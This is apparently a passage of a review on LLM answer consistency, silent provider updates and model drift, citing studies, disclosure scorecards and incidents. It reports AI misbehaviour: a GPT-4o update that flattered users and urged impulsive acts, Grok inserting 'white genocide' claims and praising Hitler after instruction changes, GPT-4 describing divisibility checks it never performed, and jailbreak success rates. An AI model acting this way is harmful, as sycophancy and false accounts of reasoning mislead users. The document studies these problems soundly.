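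Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for errors that vary from run to run and state that it doesn't help with systematic errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined systematic errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

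When Tan and colleagues tested four smaller models, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between runs with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. This gap is largely due to the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary between runs. Methods that don't compare runs also did worse on self-consistent errors. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones.

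Newer and stronger models also make errors of this kind. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They mostly varied the questions instead of rerunning them unchanged, for instance by rewording them, reordering the options or translating them. This is a harder test of consistency than repeating the same question. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.8.

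| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. Yet 60% of all errors were among the consistent answers, because there were almost nine times as many of them. Accepting only consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Requiring perfect consistency lowered the share of all answers that were consistent but wrong only slightly, from 5.24% to 5.05%.

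A second model can catch some of these errors. In the study by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. The two finance models' errors overlapped much more. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Those figures imply that each model was wrong on roughly 10% of the items, and that when one was wrong, the other was right only about a third of the time.

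### How much agreement improves the odds

Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. They took 50 samples per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics. In all twelve comparisons, the most common answer tended to be right more often when a larger share of runs gave it, but the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

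The link between agreement and correctness was weakest for the most consistent model. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of runs on average, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so in 82%. But the most common answer was right on 48% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. In a small check with ten runs on 48 questions, Ding found the same pattern in Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate.

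The next table compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those where the runs agreed. Ding counted the runs as agreeing if at least 80% of them gave the same answer, while Pinhanez and colleagues required nine out of ten.

| Study | Model and questions | Questions with agreement | Right on all questions | Right where answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, general knowledge, temperature 0.3 | 99% | 70% | 71% |
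| Pinhanez and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, general knowledge, temperature 0.3 | 79% | 65% | 73% |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, general knowledge, temperature 1.0 | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1, science | 77% | 48% | 52% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 mini, science | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 mini, science, told to reason step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| Zhang, Gondara and Novikova | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 90% | 91% | 94% |

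The accuracy of an agreed answer depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy, which someone who can't check the answers usually doesn't know. Agreement is most informative when the model answers many questions inconsistently. Mixtral was consistent on almost every question, so its consistency did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising Llama 3 8B's temperature from 0.3 to 1 made consistency a stricter test. The share of all questions that the model got consistently wrong fell from 22% to 7%, but the share it got consistently right also fell, from 58% to 43%.

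Runs of a multiple-choice question sometimes agree on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Ding also acknowledges that some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

Even weak agreement can save money by reducing the number of samples needed. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a clear majority has formed used 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, with the same error rate.

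### What a changed verdict reveals

Most language models return an answer without showing how close the decision was. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied a model called Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. In one task, Jev judged whether students' chemistry answers met the criteria in a marking scheme, or rubric. A criterion counted as met if Jev gave that verdict a probability of at least 0.5.

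Over five passes through 819 such judgments, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once. In each case, the average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold. On a larger set of 8,392 judgments, Jev was wrong 46% of the time when the probability was that close to 0.5, and less than 10% of the time when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. A changed verdict was thus a sign that Jev's judgment was little more accurate than chance.

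However, few of Jev's errors came with this warning. It got 163 of the 819 judgments wrong, but only about 24 of its verdicts changed between passes. Even if all 24 were errors, about 85% of its mistakes would have been the same in all five passes. Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, returned identical probabilities for every judgment that Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a few minutes later, but it was still wrong on 20% of the chemistry judgments and 28% of the judgments about chatbots' health advice.

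Other models often shared Jev's errors. The researchers picked out the 84 errors Jev was most confident about on seven further sets of texts, mostly essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Three language models gave the same wrong rating in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. The human raters had disagreed on most of the items that several people had rated, so some of these "errors" are open to dispute.

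### Does forced determinism hide uncertainty?

Removing instability might do harm if instability can be a warning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues this against Thinking Machines Lab, which treats nondeterminism as a fault to fix. According to the paper, a model represents a distribution of possible answers, and reducing it to one fixed answer hides both the model's uncertainty and its rare failures.

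The argument is sound as a criticism of relying on one greedy answer. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of sampled runs, a greedy run may never produce it, while 100 sampled runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Joshi and colleagues' evidence also compares single or greedy runs with many sampled ones.

This criticism is much weaker when applied to exact arithmetic. A tester can run SGLang's deterministic mode with random sampling and 100 different seeds, see how the answers are spread, and get the same 100 answers next week. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish identical output from a stable spread of outputs, and a system can provide both.

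Exact arithmetic removes the accidental variation between runs at temperature zero. That variation is a poor measure of doubt, because it arises mostly when the most likely options are nearly tied. If a model gives "no" a probability of 27%, greedy runs will almost never produce it.

Reading the probabilities from a single run, as Jev allows, is no substitute for repeated runs when a model reasons before it answers. Bahuguna looked at runs in which Qwen2.5 7B chose a different option from its usual one. In at least half of them, the model gave the letter it chose more than 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter. It had already written the reasoning that led to that letter, so the uncertainty lay in which line of reasoning it would follow, and only new samples of the whole answer can reveal that.

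## What providers change behind a model name

Answer counts from many runs describe a system only until the provider changes it. Providers change their systems often, and many of these changes keep the same model name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider doesn't disclose it publicly. A stricter safety filter can therefore be a silent update even if the model's weights haven't changed, while a new model with proper release notes is not one.

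### The parts of a deployed system

The weights are one part of the system that answers a question. In a chatbot, software may first choose which of several models will answer and how long that model may reason. The software places the system prompt, standing instructions from the provider, ahead of the user's question and may add documents from a search. The model then computes its answer in a particular number format on particular serving software. Safety classifiers, programs that check for dangerous content, may block the question or the reply.

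| Part | How a change can alter an answer | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training changes what the model knows and prefers | A new snapshot name, but nothing behind an alias |
| Number format | Coarser rounding reverses near-ties between tokens | Usually nothing |
| Serving software and hardware | Sums come out slightly differently | A new fingerprint code, where the provider returns one |
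| System prompt | New instructions affect length, tone or subject in every conversation | Nothing, unless the provider publishes the prompt |
| Safety classifiers | A stricter filter blocks an answer the model would have given | A refusal, but not whether the filter is new |
| Retrieval | The model reads different documents before answering | Different links, if the product shows them |
| Routing | A different model answers | Usually nothing |
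| Reasoning budget | The model spends less effort on a hard problem | A shorter wait, or a changed setting |

OpenAI's system fingerprint, the clearest of these signs, is still ambiguous because it also changes when customers alter the parameters of their requests, and a new fingerprint doesn't show which part of the system changed.

Routing is even harder to observe. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose API responses report which route a request took. (An API is the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.) Reasoning budgets are more visible in ChatGPT, where users can choose a thinking level, but OpenAI tells them it will keep adjusting the settings behind those levels as its models evolve.

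The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Inference hosts are companies that run models, often other companies' models, for paying customers. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The host Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit number format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together disclosed the number format.

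A provider's chatbot and its API can differ too. None of the seven providers with both disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using, so a developer who tests "GPT-5" through the API can't assume that someone using the chatbot gets the same system.

### Snapshots, aliases and redirects

Customers who request an alias get improvements automatically, but they also get every other change. DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases behind that name over nineteen months. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it kept both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder so existing software would keep working. It upgraded both to the new model, so anyone who compared the two names after that was testing the same model twice.

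DeepSeek recorded these updates in its release notes, but the model name in the software stayed the same, so customers had to read the notes to learn about them.

Model names can also mislead because providers change their naming conventions. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot of that version. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these newer names are aliases, and Abraham and Bucknall at one point list claude-sonnet-4-6 as one. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the older aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, so a month-long study that used an alias could easily have begun on one snapshot and ended on another.

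A redirect can turn even a specific version name into an alias. Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of how long fairness audits of language models remain valid, that Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. Google announced the change in its changelog, and software that used the old name kept receiving answers, now from the newer model.

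Retirement is easier to notice, because requests to a retired model fail. Before retiring a model, OpenAI emails customers who are actively using it and publishes the shutdown date in a list that software can check automatically. But a model can be withdrawn from one service and remain available in another. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but leave the API unchanged for the time being. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users objected. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10.

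### What providers promise

Facchini compared the documentation and contracts of five providers and one host as they stood on October 29, 2026. One person classified all 43 passages with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether a second reader would classify them the same way. The table gives each company's stated minimum notice for retiring a generally available model, along with a recent case.

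| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 1, 2027 |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed on May 14, 2026 |

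OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the short notice. These are only two cases, and OpenAI did give the full six months for GPT-5 and o3, announcing in June 2026 that they would shut down on December 11.

Four of the six companies offer names that are meant to stay fixed. Facchini judged that only Anthropic promises this without restriction, and even its promise doesn't cover the serving system around the weights. Anthropic tells customers that if they notice a change under a stable name, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. In July 2026, for example, it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter.

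According to Facchini, the companies' standard contracts include none of these promises. The contracts let the companies change or discontinue the service, and the notice periods are in documentation that a company can edit at any time. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

### Why providers make so many changes

Competition is the most general reason providers change their models, since a provider that stops improving its model or cutting its costs will lose customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists more specific reasons. Providers may replace hardware or software to make a model faster, retrain it to resist newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training), or adjust its behaviour. The researchers also suggest that some might quietly serve a cheaper version that rounds its numbers more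 coarsely, or switch to a smaller model at busy times.

They offer these last two as possibilities, without an example. Anthropic has denied ever making its models worse on purpose. The incidents that providers have explained in detail had other causes, mainly attempts at improvement that went wrong and, at xAI, employees who changed instructions without approval.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers,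 and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the new version based on the positive results.

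The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with corrective instructions, and the old model again. Someone who asked for advice about a conflict at work on Saturday and again on Wednesday could have received quite different answers under the same model name.

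OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Its developer, xAI, said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI gave this explanation nearly two days later.

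Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok during the episode by posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. Grok replied about South Africa. She concluded that someone had written the response into the system, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points.

Afterwards xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. The company had blamed an employee once before, in February, when Grok was instructed to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

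Neither measure prevented another failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a software update that had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. xAI identified the lines responsible by removing them one after another and testing the result. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

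### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model, mainly in its programming tool, Claude Code.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the program seem frozen. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default, many felt that the program had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

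A fault introduced on March 26 was much harder to see. Anthropic had meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with a shrinking record of why it had made its earlier choices. It forgot things and repeated itself until Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

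Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Customers who sent requests directly to the API used the same models under the same names but were never affected, so testing the API would not have revealed the problems.

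### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The companies wrote these accounts voluntarily. In a scorecard published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall checked the public record of nine providers against 29 questions to find out what they routinely disclose. The questions cover version names, release notes, retirement, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can monitor the service. Four further questions apply to the seven hosts.

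The average provider scored 16.4 of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere scored a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to it. The individual answers are more informative than the total, which adds up questions of very unequal importance.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
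| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders tie a response to the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

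Release notes mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both figures) also describe changes in how existing models behave.

One rater did all the scoring. A co-author checked the scores against more than 270 entries of evidence but didn't score the providers independently, so the study doesn't show how often two raters would agree. The zero in the last row is more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. It covers only what companies make public, not their internal records. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, which may have lowered its score.

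OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't state which snapshot produced which result. Customers who request gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API therefore can't tell from the report which results apply to that snapshot. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

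Even if an API response named the snapshot, that name would only be the provider's statement, and an outsider couldn't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers were the ones the provider tested. The host Replicate goes further by labelling each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so altered contents would get a different code. Customers can therefore request exactly the version they tested, though they still have to trust Replicate to run it.

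A service's terms of use may restrict outsiders from testing it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Five other providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict competing uses in terms that could also cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, partly because of benchmarking, according to press reports.

### Legal duties to disclose

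The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and an accompanying code of practice covers monitoring and the reporting of updates. But the rules rely on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change and rarely tie them to a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to further training of a model. A new system prompt, filter or router needs hardly any computing power, but the Grok incidents show that a few lines of instructions can greatly change how a model behaves.

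Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that another company's product relies on. A company that sells a high-risk system built on someone else's model will have to monitor that system for as long as it is in use, while the original provider decides when the model changes. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar problem. Employers must commission an independent bias audit, which counts as evidence for up to a year. The longest notice period in Facchini's comparison is six months, so a provider could announce and complete a model's retirement while the audit is still legally current.

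Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague terms:

- A large shift in abilities or refusals on a fixed set of tests would require a new safety evaluation.
- A smaller but measurable drift in answers would require updated documentation.
- Any change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router or reasoning budget would require an entry in a public log within a set time.

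Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test services in good faith. They expect providers to resist, because the duties would add costs and make quick changes harder, and they don't specify how large a shift should count. Providers could also tune their systems to the fixed tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some of them secret, which would make this harder but not impossible.

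## Documented drift in deployed models

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking them the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots, but a customer who used a model name without a date would have moved from the March version to the June version without changing anything.

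The first edition of the paper covered four tasks, and a revised edition added four more. The table shows the share of items that each version succeeded on or, for sensitive questions, answered directly.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising prime numbers (first edition) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Counting happy numbers, told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
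| Counting happy numbers, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% |
| Answering sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Writing a program that works exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Writing a program that works once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1.

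### Why the prime-number result shrank

All 500 numbers in the first edition's prime test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On a list of only primes, switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" lowers a model's score from 100% to 0%, so a new default answer can look like the loss of a skill.

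Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the models mostly did not do the arithmetic their answers described. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible prime divisors up to 139 and answered that none of them divided it, without testing any.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy fell less, from 84.0% to 51.1%. On a balanced list like this, always answering "composite" scores 50%. If the results on the original primes stayed the same, the new figures imply that the March version recognised about 70% of the composites and the June version almost all of them. The March version was therefore doing somewhat better than guessing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism explains only part of the fall. The March version probably did much worse on their composites because they had excluded those with a factor below 30.

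### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. They say models acquire their abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Later, cheaper training, known as fine-tuning, shapes how the model responds, and developers redo it regularly.

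The happy-number results fit this account. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the two versions of GPT-4 did about equally well. The instruction raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in the March version but only 3.2 in the June version, so the main change was in how the model responded to the instruction. On the original prime test, the average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in an October talk that getting the same ability from the model now took slightly different prompts.

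The programming result mostly reflected formatting. Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent each reply unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a programming exercise website. The June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code to format it for display, and the judge rejected it. With the extra text removed, the June version solved more of the 50 problems than the March version. The models had still stopped following an instruction, which matters to anyone whose software runs the code automatically.

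Formatting can also create an apparent improvement. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a software tool that required replies in a fixed format. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. At least some of the March failures were correct answers that the tool couldn't parse.

Other changes affected GPT-4's willingness to answer more than its skill. It answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. It also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak prompt, which got it to answer 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

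GPT-3.5 kept answering the poll questions, but 27% of its opinions changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to compare this change with run-to-run variation. The two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and the two runs of the June version to 7.0%. The difference between versions was thus about four to ten times as large as the difference between two runs of the same version.

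The study therefore establishes that behaviour changed a great deal in three months. It doesn't show a general decline in ability, and its authors didn't claim one. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it is "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were improving or declining. Asked whether 17,077 is prime, GPT-4 answered correctly in March but wrongly replied with just "No" in June, which would have misled a user who couldn't check the answer, whatever the model was capable of.

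### An investment audit repeated over 13 months

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI distinguished, while Facchini tested whether a single snapshot keeps behaving the same way. In Facchini's audit, a model acts as a venture capitalist, reads a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and decides whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university change. The name signals the founder's gender and one of six origins, and the university is either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

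Facchini's audit combined 36 names with six universities to make 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per pitch. Facchini ran four models on September 14, 2025, and six on September 14, 2026. On October 18 and 19, 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones. The audit took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second date, only one of the four 2025 models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available to Facchini under its old name. The table shows six of the nine effects Facchini measured in this model. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

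| Difference in investment by GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite compared with other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women compared with men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French compared with white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma compared with white American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese compared with US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
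| British compared with US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966. The advantage for French names disappeared, and the disadvantages for Chinese and British universities shrank.

All four changes were statistically significant when Facchini treated every call as a separate observation, even after correction for testing nine effects. But GPT-4.1's responses also vary between names of the same gender and origin, and the audit used only 36 names. In a stricter test that allowed for this variation, no single change remained significant after correction, though a joint test of all nine effects was still significant (p = 0.005). The audit is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that the elite advantage shrank.

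#### Drift or run-to-run noise

The audit only partly separates drift from noise. Thousands of calls average out the randomness of individual answers, so the elite effect has a margin of error of about 0.05 in each run. The 2025 and 2026 prompts are byte-identical, which rules out a change in wording. But all the calls in a run were made within a short period, so anything unusual about the service at that time could affect the whole run. Measuring this variation would take several separate runs at each date, and Facchini made only one per date.

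The October run is a partial check. GPT-4.1's elite effect moved by only about 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the preceding year. Facchini reports that the yearly change was ten times as large, but that ratio depends heavily on the 0.01 difference, which is well within the margin of error.

Other models changed more in those five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remained significant in the strict test, and the share of its answers that named exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats this fall as instability because the effect had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini can't say whether Claude's change was a lasting shift or noise. If unchanged models can vary this much between runs, GPT-4.1's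 change over the year could be noise too.

The 2025 data don't include the model name that the service returned with each answer, so only the program code shows which model Facchini requested. Even if the answers did change, the outputs can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or altered the system around it.

#### The successors

Facchini also compared each 2025 model with its successor. The table gives the elite advantage in euros and as Cohen's d. For GPT-4.1 it uses the September 2026 run, so that OpenAI's two models can be compared on the same day. The other pairs are a year apart.

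| Old model and successor | Elite advantage, old | Elite advantage, new | Cohen's d, old | Cohen's d, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions, so an auditor who reported only one would give an incomplete account. Mistral's advantage shrank in euros while its d more than doubled, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000 in the new model.

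DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so a regulator who looked only at the amounts paid out would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 audit would therefore have correctly predicted which founders the 2026 models favoured, but not the size of their advantage.

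### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with delusions, found a much larger change. The study used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and pseudo-scientific ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

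Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August conversations from the SpiralBench benchmark that began with the same openings. The model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same in both months, so a general change in the procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the comparison relies on grades from GPT-5 and on only one conversation per opening. Two human assistants also graded the October conversations and gave average scores of 5.05 for helpful and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of about 2.6.

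The paper describes the version as unchanged, but gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using, according to OpenAI's documentation. The results most likely changed because OpenAI pointed the name at a different model. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, so the change may have been deliberate and, for vulnerable users, an improvement. Still, a researcher who published the August result under that model name would have described a chatbot that no longer existed by October.

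Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API and the chatbot at the same point in time. GPT-4o's harmful-behaviour score was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 on the ChatGPT website.

### Studies that found stability

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) found no significant upward or downward trend in the scores of one dated GPT-4o snapshot. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, they gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The average score over 6,930 answers was 0.63 out of 1.

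Tschisgale and Wulff found cycles of several hours to about a week, which accounted for 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. Together, the cycles moved the average by up to 0.14. Chance explains much of the remaining variation, since individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, which gives the average of ten a standard error of about 0.08. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that OpenAI's servers take shortcuts at busy times. The evidence is indirect, the timing only roughly matches the daily and weekly rhythm they predicted, and the study covers a single problem. If the cycles are real, a researcher who tests a model on a Monday morning and again on a Saturday night could mistake them for drift.

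*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's average performance on a data-analysis task was relatively stable over five days, although it responded faster at the weekend. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested current models once a day from August 17 to 31, 2026, on about 100 everyday tasks, such as reading information from photos. Scores fluctuated enough that the top three models often swapped places, and some models varied more than others.

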